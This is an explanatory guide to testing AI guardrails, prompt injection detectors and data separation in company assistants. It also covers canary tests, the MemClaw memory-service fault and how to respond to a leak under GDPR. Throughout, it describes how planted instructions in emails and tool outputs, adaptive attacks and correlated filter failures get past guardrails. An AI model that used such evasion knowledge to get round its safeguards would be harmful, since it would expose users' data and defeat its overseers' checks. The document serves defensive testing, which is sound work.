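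However, checking a record can't prevent many of the harms that companies worry about. For example, Pal and colleagues describe a ride-booking assistant that someone coaxes into giving medical advice, which no ACL could prevent. They report that in production their guardrail allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block and blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. Deterministic designs also have drawbacks. *ClawGuard* notes that CaMeL, which freezes an agent's plan in advance, doesn't suit open-ended agents that choose their tools as they go.

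Deterministic controls also fail, so no company has a boundary if that means a control that never fails. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee depends on every action passing through the gate and on the gate's code being correct. Eight of Toyoda and colleagues' 15 actions bypassed a gateway combined with the agent's own rules, and Copilot's label rule had a bug for weeks.

But the two kinds of control fail differently. The label fault affected particular folders, a single test could reveal it, and a patch could fix it. Testing can't find all of a classifier's errors in advance, because some will occur on messages that nobody has written yet. Its error rate is measured on past traffic, while an attacker looks for messages it misses and reuses them. A fixed classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a message that gets through once will keep getting through until someone updates the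 classifier.

Passwords and encryption keys are also only probably safe, but the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in a trillion attempts is about 3 in 10²⁷, and clever wording doesn't raise that chance. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a classifier facing an inventive attacker, and Pal and colleagues don't claim one. They call their system one layer of defence, and their evaluation leaves out hidden instructions in documents and harmful tool calls in the middle of a task.

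Bhattarai and Vu are therefore right about anything a company has a rule for. If one missed message could give Bob the salary table, the system lacks a permission check, and a better classifier won't fix that. For the ride-booking assistant, the guardrail may be the main control available, and the company has to decide whether it can accept the error rate.

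## Testing whether guardrails work

A company has to measure a guardrail's error rate on its own system before it can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Published figures are a poor substitute because the same guardrail can catch nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another.

### A test procedure

Suppose the example company wants to stop outsiders such as Dan from using emails to extract restricted figures through the assistant. It can test a guardrail for this in seven steps:

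1. Write down the event to prevent, such as "a figure from a finance file appears in a message to someone who may not read that file".
2. Collect harmless text from real work, including supplier emails and tool outputs, in every language the staff use. Mask personal data and restrict access to the collection.
3. Collect attacks aimed at that event, including some that succeed when the guardrail is off.
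4. Use part of each collection to set the threshold. Hide the rest from the vendor and from the engineers who tune the guardrail.
5. Run the whole system on the hidden cases, first without the guardrail and then with it. Run each case several times, because a model's answers vary.
6. Have testers who can see what gets through try to defeat the guardrail.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the guardrail, the instructions or the tools. Replace hidden cases once engineers have used them to fix faults.

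The test has to use the same time and length limits as the live system. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test in which a model reasoned about each message before judging it. The model used up its length allowance before reaching a verdict on 39% of the attacks, compared with 3% of the harmless messages. The software treated an unfinished verdict as "harmless", so the guardrail caught only 55% of attacks.

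Small samples can also make a guardrail look better than it is. In the same study, several models raised no false alarms on 150 harmless messages, but their true false positive rate could still have been as high as 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. For a company with 10,000 harmless requests a day, a 2.4% rate would mean 240 false alarms a day. By the same calculation, the company would need to test about 3,700 harmless messages without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

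### Five measurements

The table shows invented results for a test with 200 attacks, 1,000 harmless messages and 200 harmless tasks.

| Measurement | Calculation | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks flagged ÷ all attacks | None | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages | None | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that cause the event ÷ all attacks | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |
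| Task success rate | Harmless tasks done correctly ÷ all harmless tasks | 170 ÷ 200 = 85% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Added delay | Median response time with the guardrail minus the time without it | None | 80 milliseconds |

The guardrail detected 90% of the attacks but prevented only 48 of the 60 disclosures, or 80%. The other 140 attacks would have failed anyway, so detecting them raised the detection rate without preventing any disclosures. Without the first run, the company might have credited the guardrail with stopping all 188 attacks that failed.

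Task success fell by five percentage points even though the guardrail flagged only 1% of harmless messages. An agent may read several messages for one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task. The company should also record the delay for the slowest requests, because the median can be low even when some waits are long.

### Detecting an attack and preventing a disclosure

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 defences for RAG systems and argue that researchers use "protection" to mean several different things. In 21 of the studies (17.8%), the main measure was whether protected content leaked, in an answer or through reconstruction of the source. The largest group, 47 studies, measured whether the system resisted manipulation or credited the right sources. A system could ignore every hidden instruction in that kind of test and still quote the salary table to Bob when he asks for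 it.

In one experiment, an attacker recovered nearly half of the hidden facts despite the pattern rule, and could match an answer to its exact source document 42.5% of the time. A test that counted only copied passages would have given the rule a perfect score, because no copied passages got through.

A low disclosure rate may also mean the attack was weak. In one study in the survey, the attack recovered almost nothing from medical notes even without a defence, so its failure against the defended system did not show that the defence worked.

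Detectors can also flag legitimate work because it contains suspicious words. Siu and colleagues point out that if a detector flags every instruction in incoming data, it will block instructions from authorised users too. A test therefore needs pairs of cases with the same words but different senders or tasks.

Detecting an attack without blocking it still has some value, because staff can learn that it happened. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for testing AI firewalls, gives full credit for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, and 25% for logging it without blocking it. A product that logged every attack and blocked none would therefore score 25%. Buyers should ask for the number of attacks in each category, because a combined score doesn't show how many got through.

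### Results on the text that agents read

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who wrote the RAG survey) compares 15 prompt injection detectors on the kinds of text that agents receive from their tools. Two of the three text collections came from simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without an attack, recorded 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, then planted instructions in the data and ran the same calls again. The third collection, BIPIA, has emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

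The table shows six of the detectors. The false alarm figures are for each detector's default threshold. For the attack figures, Liu set the threshold separately on each collection to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
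| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. When Liu left out the attacks from the half of BIPIA meant for training, PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%, because the remaining attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. A hidden test set must therefore differ from the training data in more than its exact wording.

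Horizon-Labs scored highest in both agent tests. Liu searched five public sources of its training data and found no attacks copied from any of the three collections. Its developers had trained it on the relevant kind of text, documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, but it still missed most of the BIPIA attacks.

A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did the same on τ-bench, but its detection rate on one didn't predict its rate on the other well. A company can therefore use published tests to rule out detectors that raise too many false alarms, but it has to measure detection rates for itself. The published detection rates are somewhat too high because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless text as in the test.

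At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. Its false alarms included a tool's message that a password had been updated. Adjusting the input can reduce false alarms. When Liu labeled the text as a tool result in the input to another detector, Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Liu also tried two general-purpose models as judges and gave them the user's request along with the tool output. The judges caught between 54.3% and 78.3% of the attacks in the two agent tests, fewer than the best detectors, and used more computation. Liu tried only one set of instructions for the judges, so better instructions might improve the results.

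Guardrails that check an agent's actions also vary widely in accuracy. In *StepShield* (2026), a pattern-based guard caught 86% of the runs in which an agent misbehaved but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A model judge caught 95.4% of the misbehaving runs and flagged only 5.6% of the harmless ones, but that false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a company where one in 10,000 requests is an attack.

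### Ordinary writing and other languages

A detector that handles ordinary writing well may still flag too many tool outputs. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, far below its rates for tool outputs. A company whose agent reads both ordinary writing and tool outputs needs to test the detector on each.

Harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a security training email that quotes one, is harder for guardrails to classify. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guardrails on such prompts. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none, but its developers ran the test.

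A guardrail can have a low false positive rate because it is lenient. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while another guardrail, JBShield, rejected one. The paper attributes the difference to JBShield's more permissive rules, which also let more attacks through.

Checking the answer as well as the question can reduce false alarms. *SoK* (2025) compared guardrails against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Checks that read both the question and the answer had consistently lower false positive rates than checks by the same model that read only the question. However, they can't produce a result until the answer exists.

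The language of a user's request can affect a guard's verdict even when it has nothing to do with the attack. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger of the security company Kontext tested 19 guards on 1,220 proposed tool calls. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic but left everything else, including the tool call, unchanged. They also made trivial changes to the spacing of the English requests to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

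When requests were in Amharic, the false positive rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the detection rate of the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B fell by 7.4 points. The changes were smaller for most guards, but averages can hide serious failures on individual requests. For example, translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

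Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in any language they were tested in. Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave exactly the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request, so its results were stable because they didn't depend on the request. That worked on this benchmark, but such a guard may fail to distinguish a deletion that Bob asked for from the same deletion planted by Dan.

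### Vendors' own tests

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, against three commercial rivals. The 1,018 test items came from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests, including prompt injection, hate speech and violence. People on the team reviewed every item and decided that 852 should be blocked and 166 were harmless.

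| Product | Harmful items blocked, of 852 | Harmless items wrongly blocked, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard (the testers' own) | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

Even the harmless items came from attack datasets, so the false positive rates don't describe ordinary office work. DKnownAI Guard classified only one more of those items correctly than the AWS product did. Li and colleagues also used different thresholds, counting any sign of harmful content in Azure's result as a block but accepting only high-confidence results from Lakera. A buyer could reasonably try all four products, but this ranking isn't a good basis for choosing between them.

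*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports another developer's test of its own guardrail, which caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections and 88% of English ones. The developers disclose that at least 27.1% of the Russian test set overlapped with their training data, so the Russian figure probably overstates how well the guardrail would catch new attacks. The median check took 14.3 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds for a much larger guardrail in the same test.

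### What outside laboratories test

Outside laboratories are starting to test these products too. SecureIQLab plans 32 scenarios, eight of which check that products don't interfere with legitimate work. These eight include security training material, invoice numbers that resemble passwords, prompts in several languages and long contracts. The laboratory will start with each vendor's recommended default settings and run every case more than once. Its plan leaves out standalone firewalls for agents, so buyers can't infer much about complex tool use from a good score.

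NSS Labs, another testing company, doesn't give vendors full access to its test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune their products to the test. Its method also covers tool calls, audit records and performance. According to Knowles (2026) in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the company's white paper on guardrail testing. AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails, so buyers should ask who paid for a test and who chose the cases.

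A certificate may not come with error rates. In September 2026, a Huawei firewall passed a Chinese standards laboratory's first AI firewall test, according to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026). The article includes praise for the product's accuracy but no detection rate or false positive rate. A buyer would need both rates to compare it with other firewalls.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a guardrail against a fixed set of attacks overstates its protection because the attacks don't change in response to it. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed and try something else. Developers can also tune a guardrail to a public attack set, deliberately or not, until its score is a poor measure of how well it stops new attacks.

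*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Published results for most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers put considerable resources into the attacks, so the 90% figure indicates what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often everyday attacks succeed.

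*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a large gap. Defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, failed against up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks. The fixed test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. That choice may account for part of the gap.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attempts, using an attacking model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model under attack to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check written in ordinary application code had no leaks in 15,000 attempts.

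That result is encouraging, but it probably depended on the secrets being known in advance. Application code can search an answer for a particular password, but nobody can list every sentence that would reveal the company's plan to buy a rival.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe. *RAISED* (2026) reports one in which the attacking software never got a useful signal about which attempts were better, and it does not count the failure as evidence for its defence. That is a good standard for vendors, whose test reports should show that the same attack method works when the defence is off.

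Tests in which an attacker asks several questions and adapts to the answers are still uncommon. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 studies and found only 11 that allowed this. Most of the studies (108) reported that their defence improved protection, and 72 of the 118 gave no measure of statistical uncertainty. Developers nearly always tested their own defences.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% by the 100th. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the company would need to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

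Real attempts to get past a guardrail are rarely independent. Suppose a guardrail always blocks 99 kinds of attack and always misses the hundredth. Its average miss rate across the 100 kinds is 1%, but an attacker who tries each kind once will certainly succeed, while one who keeps repeating a blocked attack never will.

An attacker who learns from earlier answers can extract hidden information much faster than one who makes independent attempts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts with one question. Three independent questions at that rate would have recovered about 10%, but the attacker recovered 48.3% by adapting to earlier answers.

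The company can limit how many attempts a user or an outside sender gets, and alert staff to repeated failures. It should then test the guardrails with at least that many attempts. A limit on each account helps less if an attacker can open new accounts or send emails from many addresses.

### Filters that miss the same attacks

Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

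Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose all three filters always miss one kind of attack that makes up 5% of the total, and their other errors are independent. Each filter then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, which brings its total to 10%. Together the three miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

This is about 50 times the figure for fully independent filters.

Liu's tests suggest that shared weaknesses are common. One group of BIPIA attacks contained requests for the model to do a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard, which had been trained on similar examples, caught 93% of them. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. A company that combined several of those other detectors could still miss most of this group.

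*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to defeat several at once. This is sensible, but different detectors can still share a weakness. The company should run all its detectors on the same attacks and count how many attacks get past all of them, instead of multiplying the vendors' miss rates. It should also count the false alarms from the combination.

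For anything that has an ACL, a permission check makes a better second layer than another text classifier.

### What a buyer should ask to see

| Ask to see | Block the release if |
|---|---|
| Results for the whole system, with and without the guardrail, on cases hidden from the vendor | Restricted content reaches someone who may not read it, or an agent takes a forbidden action |
| False alarms and task success on the company's own traffic, with sample sizes | The true false positive rate could plausibly be higher than staff can handle |
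| Separate results for each language, type of file and tool | One that the company uses fails, even if the average passes |
| An adaptive test by people outside the vendor, with the number of attempts | An attack succeeds within the limits the company will enforce, or the same method doesn't work with the defence off |
| What happens when a check crashes, times out or receives too much text | A payment or a message to an outsider goes ahead unchecked |

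Buyers should also ask what data the vendor used for training and how it set the threshold. If the vendor won't say, buyers can still test the product but should disregard the vendor's published scores.

One disclosure to the wrong person is enough to block the release, even if the guardrail caught 99% of the attacks. Engineers should fix the permission check rather than only raising the guardrail's sensitivity, then rerun the whole test.

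Some harms have no such check, such as a customer-service assistant giving medical advice. For these, the company has to set an acceptable failure rate before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. If the limit is 1%, zero failures in 150 attacks isn't enough evidence, because the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. The company would need about 370 attacks without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it tested.

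A failed test doesn't always have to delay the whole assistant. If the failures involve only outgoing email, for example, the company can release the assistant without the email tool and test that tool again after fixing the fault.

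## Testing separation between users and responding to a leak

Guardrail tests start with an attack, but one user's data can reach another user even when nobody is attacking the system. A company also needs a test in which ordinary users ask ordinary questions and testers check the results for other people's data.

### Planting canary records

Real secrets make poor test data. If the assistant tells Bob that a colleague earns $52,000, the figure may be a guess rather than a leak, and testing with real salaries reveals them to the testers. A canary record avoids both problems because it contains an invented fact that exists in only one place.

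Alice's canary might read "The Alder workshop moved to Gdansk, booking reference 7F3K92". The tester logs in as Bob and asks for the workshop's booking reference. The question must not contain the reference, because the assistant could repeat it. If each of the six characters is chosen at random from a set of 32, there are about a billion (32⁶) possible references, so a correct answer is almost certainly a leak. The tester should also look for "Gdansk" in the answers, since a summary may leave out the reference.

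Each canary needs its own wording, or the system may reject it as a duplicate. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test of the memory service MemClaw, the service's duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 test records. A canary that was never stored can't leak, so the test would pass even if users' data weren't separated.

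The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Plant a canary for every user and every tenant, and have each owner retrieve it.
2. List every route to the data, such as chat, file search, fetching a record by its identifier, agent tools, saved summaries and chat history.
3. For each pair of reader and owner, log in as the reader and ask for the owner's canary through each route.
4. Record two kinds of failure: a forbidden canary that came back, and a permitted one that didn't.
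5. Change a permission, for example by moving Bob from sales to HR. Repeat the test at once, and again after the index refreshes.
6. Delete a canary and look for it through every route, including summaries and a restored backup.
7. Repeat the run while the system is busy, and cancel some requests halfway. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 needed cancelled requests to occur, so a quiet test would have missed it.

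The table gives the correct results for the example company. Dan has no account, so in his column the canary's owner asks for an email draft addressed to Dan.

| Canary planted in | Alice | Bob | Carol | Draft to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's private memory | Return | Block | Block | Block |
| Bob's private memory | Block | Return | Block | Block |
| Carol's private memory | Block | Block | Return | Block |
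| HR folder | Return | Block | Return | Block |
| Sales folder | Block | Return | Return | Block |
| Handbook folder | Return | Return | Return | Block |

If all six routes reach every record, covering the three employees takes 18 × 6 = 108 tests, and the drafts to Dan add 6. Of these 114 tests, 54 should end in a block and 60 should return the canary.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the company. With 500 employees, there are 500 × 499 = 249,500 pairs for each route. At five seconds per chat answer, testing one route in sequence would take about two weeks. Software can test every pair much faster by calling the search and fetch functions directly, because no model has to write an answer. The company can run the slower chat tests only for each pair of departments and a random sample of people.

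### Two routes to the same record in MemClaw

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, which their group built, while it was running as a live service. They set up four teams of six AI agents within one tenant. One agent in each team stored two secrets with canaries, one for its team and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets. Of these 192 attempts, 164 should have failed.

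MemClaw can search for records by meaning or fetch a record by its identifier. An agent whose key should have limited it to its own team's records fetched another team's record by identifier. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled the fetch checked only that the record belonged to the agent's tenant.

The developers fixed the code the next day. In a retest of 96 fetches, all 36 forbidden attempts failed, and all 36 attempts by agents allowed to read other teams' records succeeded. A refused agent now gets a "not found" reply.

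| Route and test | Forbidden attempts | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch by identifier, narrow key, before the repair | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch by identifier, narrow key, after the repair | 36 | 0 |
| Search with a team filter, main test | 164 | 72 |
| Search, separate test of how facts spread | 80 | 0 |

The search results are more worrying than the fault the developers repaired. In the main search test, each search was for one team's records, but nearly half of the forbidden attempts returned another team's. The 72 results aren't necessarily breaches of permission, because the test used a key that covers the whole tenant. Margalit and colleagues report no repair or retest of the search filter. A separate search test found no leaks in 80 attempts, so a company that ran only that test would have thought the filter was sound.

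Margalit and colleagues say that the service rejects any request for another tenant's data. However, they ran every test inside one tenant, so they did not measure separation between tenants, the kind that matters most to MemClaw's customers.

Every route needs its own test because routes to the same record can run different code. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, similarly calls for document-level access rules on every query path in a vector database, including searches by meaning, by metadata or by both.

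### An empty answer can be a failed search

An assistant can also pass a canary test because it is bad at finding information. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated the conversations of 50 people over 15 days and gave each person an assistant that remembered what its owner had seen and heard. Other people then questioned the assistants, for example about a mutual friend's medical appointment. The assistants were supposed to answer 71 of these questions and withhold the answers to 73 others.

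In a test of five models that anyone can download, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the models disclosed 75% to 99% of the forbidden facts when they received the conversations that contained the answer. With other memory set-ups, they disclosed at most 19%.

Those set-ups look far safer, but only one of them answered more than 3% of the permitted questions correctly. Of the replies that didn't leak, 71.9% were some form of "I don't know", 27.5% were off topic or wrong, and only 0.6% were refusals based on permission. A keyword search left the relevant conversation out of its top ten results for 76.7% of the forbidden questions.

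A company that tested only with forbidden questions would approve such an assistant, which would start leaking when somebody improved the search. Labeling a question as forbidden in the prompt hardly helped. Models that had the answer still disclosed it 71% to 99% of the time.

Zhang and Ma score each system with the harmonic mean of the share of forbidden facts it withholds and the share of permitted facts it gives, so a system can't do well by never answering. A system that withholds 95% and gives 3% scores 2 × 0.95 × 0.03 ÷ (0.95 + 0.03), or about 6%, while an ordinary average would be 49%.

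The conversations are invented, and the models are small ones meant for personal devices, so the leak rates may not apply to a company's assistant. The test would have the same weakness with any model. Bob's failure to get Alice's canary should therefore count only if Alice gets it by asking the same question through the same route. Even then, finding no leaks is weak evidence of separation if the record was never accessible, as in the Burn-After-Use test by Zhang and colleagues.

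Testers should also inspect the records that entered the model's context. If the system retrieves Alice's canary for Bob's question, the permission check has failed, even if the model leaves the canary out of its answer.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 1,000 independent forbidden attempts produce no leaks. The highest leak rate that fits this result at the 95% confidence level is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

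where n is the number of attempts. For n = 1,000 this gives about 0.3%.

| Forbidden attempts, no leaks | Upper limit on the leak rate | Possible leaks in a million such attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (the MemClaw retest) | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| 54 (the example company) | 5.4% | 54,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Margalit and colleagues used a slightly stricter method and calculated a limit of 9.6% for their 36 attempts. The true rate may well be zero in every row, but the tests alone can't show that.

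The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 1,000 times through a deterministic check counts as only one test. Faults also tend to affect particular users, such as those whose access comes through a group inside another group. If a fault affects one employee in 500 and the testers use 50 randomly chosen accounts, they have a 90% chance of missing it, however many questions they ask.

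Code review can find faults that sampling misses. A reviewer lists every function that reads the store and confirms that each one calls the same permission check. In MemClaw, reading the code that fetches by identifier was enough to explain the leak, and no number of searches would have revealed it. Review is worse at catching wrong ACLs and faults that depend on timing, so it doesn't replace the tests.

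A rule inside the database, such as row-level security, also protects routes added later. *Multi-tenant AI agents*, from the database vendor Cockroach Labs, points out that a filter in the application can disappear even if no developer forgets it, for example when a library update changes how the software passes values or an agent writes its own query. The argument has a gap, since the database rule still relies on the application to identify the tenant correctly.

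### Logging a leak without copying the secret

To investigate a leak, the company needs to know who received which record, but it seldom needs another copy of the text. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. A draft of its logging chapter, read here in a partly Japanese edition titled *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, calls for logging the time, user, session, model version and a hash of the input. By default, the log would leave out the prompt and the answer. Software would keep their full text only after a security event, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis. The wording may differ in the final version 1.0.

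Software companies have similar rules for their own products. GitLab's *LLM logging* tells developers not to log users' inputs or complete prompts unless someone has explicitly permitted it.

For investigating separation faults, the most useful fields to add to the log are the route, the recipients, the permission decision, and the identifier, version and owner of every record that entered the context. An investigator can then open the original record if its ACL allows it. The log should use identifiers instead of file names, because a name like "Acquisition of our rival.docx" can reveal a secret. The prompt hash needs a secret key, because short prompts, like salaries, are easy to guess.

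TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* advises that logs be complete, searchable and impossible to alter. That is good advice for metadata, but a permanent log of full prompts would clash with users' requests to delete their data.

AWS recommends an alarm whenever software tries to retrieve memory from another user's or group's area. This only catches requests that the system recognises as crossing a boundary, and in MemClaw the faulty code treated the request as normal. A second program should therefore check the log for whether each user was allowed to read each record they received, and raise an alarm if not. It must use the permissions in force at the time of the request, because a user may have gained or lost access since.

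### Telling a leak from an invented answer

Suppose Bob reports that the assistant told him Alice earns $82,000. An engineer should first check the log entry for that answer. If the context included a passage from the salary table, the answer was a leak.

If no such passage appears, the figure may still have come from an earlier message, a cached answer, another user's session or a model trained on the table. A wrong figure doesn't rule out a leak either, since it may match an old version of the table. The engineer can ask the same question about an employee who doesn't exist. If the assistant gives that person a salary too, it is at least capable of inventing one.

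Several correct answers are much harder to explain as guesses than one. If salaries are round thousands and about 60 values are equally plausible, one correct guess has a 1 in 60 chance, and three in a row have a 1 in 60³ chance, or 1 in 216,000. Until the engineer has an explanation, the company should treat the report as a leak, because closing a route for a few hours does less harm than leaving a real leak open.

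### The order of response

In Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, the advice for companies whose data has reached a public AI app is to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and then assess whether to notify anyone. With a shared assistant, containment should come sooner, because every new question may expose more data. The order could be:

1. Stop the route. Block the faulty function at the gateway and leave the others running. If nobody knows which route leaked, switch off the whole assistant.
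2. Preserve evidence. Copy the logs, the software version, the index and the ACLs before anyone restarts a server or corrects a permission.
3. Find the affected users. Check every request that used the route while the fault was present, and list both the people whose data leaked and those who received it.
4. Revoke access. End the sessions and cancel the tokens involved, and replace any password or key that appeared in leaked text.
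5. Clear derived copies, including summaries, memory entries, cached answers and drafts. Keep one sealed copy as evidence.
6. Notify the people and authorities who have to know.
7. Retest. Repeat the request that leaked, then run the whole canary table before reopening the route.

Engineers in a hurry can easily skip the second step. After the MemClaw repair, nobody could reproduce the original fault on the live service, so the only evidence for it is one dated observation and a reading of the code.

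The fifth step depends on records of where each entry came from. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and traced all 50 back to the original. Each step of the trace took about 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough to use during an incident. A model trained on the leaked text also counts as a derived copy.

The draft AISVS chapter requires response plans with specific steps for events such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. Its list doesn't include leaks between users that happen without an attacker, so a company should add them. A guide from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) includes a chapter on attacks against outside model providers, which matters when a company can't itself block the path of a leak or copy the evidence.

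### Whom to notify, and by when

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), accidental disclosure of personal data is a breach even if there is no attacker and the recipient is a colleague, as when Bob sees Alice's salary. Under Article 33, the company must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the affected people under Article 34.

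The 72 hours include weekends. If an engineer confirms a leak at 17:00 on Friday, the company has until 17:00 on Monday to report it. It may supply details later, but it needs logs from which it can draw up a first list of affected people within hours. The company must also document breaches it doesn't report. A supplier that processes data for other companies must tell them about a breach without undue delay, so they can meet their own deadlines.

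These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. The Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but no obligation had changed by 3 November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council also wants each country to have a single place for reporting incidents. Talks with the European Parliament will start once it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

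Britain's version of the GDPR has the same 72-hour limit. In the United States, the duties vary by state and industry. A leaked acquisition memo may contain no personal data but can still trigger duties under contracts or stock market rules, so the company's lawyers should see the list of leaked records early.

### Evidence for an audit

OWASP's best-known publication on the subject lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the 2026 edition draws on thousands of real incidents and links its entries to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. SC Media reports that disclosure of sensitive information ranks second, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which include faults in document search, rank ninth.

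AISVS is meant to give auditors detailed technical tests. Lists of risks don't include these, and neither does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how an organisation should manage AI risks. AISVS has chapters on access control, memory and vector databases, the Model Context Protocol and logging, and a companion wiki lists audit steps and the evidence to collect. The requirements have three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second for systems that process personal data.

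The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* call for an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A year is too long to wait between canary tests, which software can run every night. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tell auditors to confirm that vendor contracts include audit requirements. Without such a clause, a customer may be unable to see the logs that would show whether its data leaked.

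| What the auditor asks | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Who was allowed to read what? | Dated copies of ACLs and group lists |
| Does every route enforce this? | Canary results for each route, including permitted reads |
| How soon does a change take effect? | Timed tests after removing access and after deleting a record |
| Could the tests have missed a route? | The list of functions that read the store, with review notes and database rules |
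| Would the company notice a leak? | A drill in which staff have to find a deliberate leak of a canary from the logs |

The drill is worth running before a real incident. If staff need four days to work out who received one canary during the drill, the company is unlikely to have a useful list of affected people within 72 hours of a real leak.
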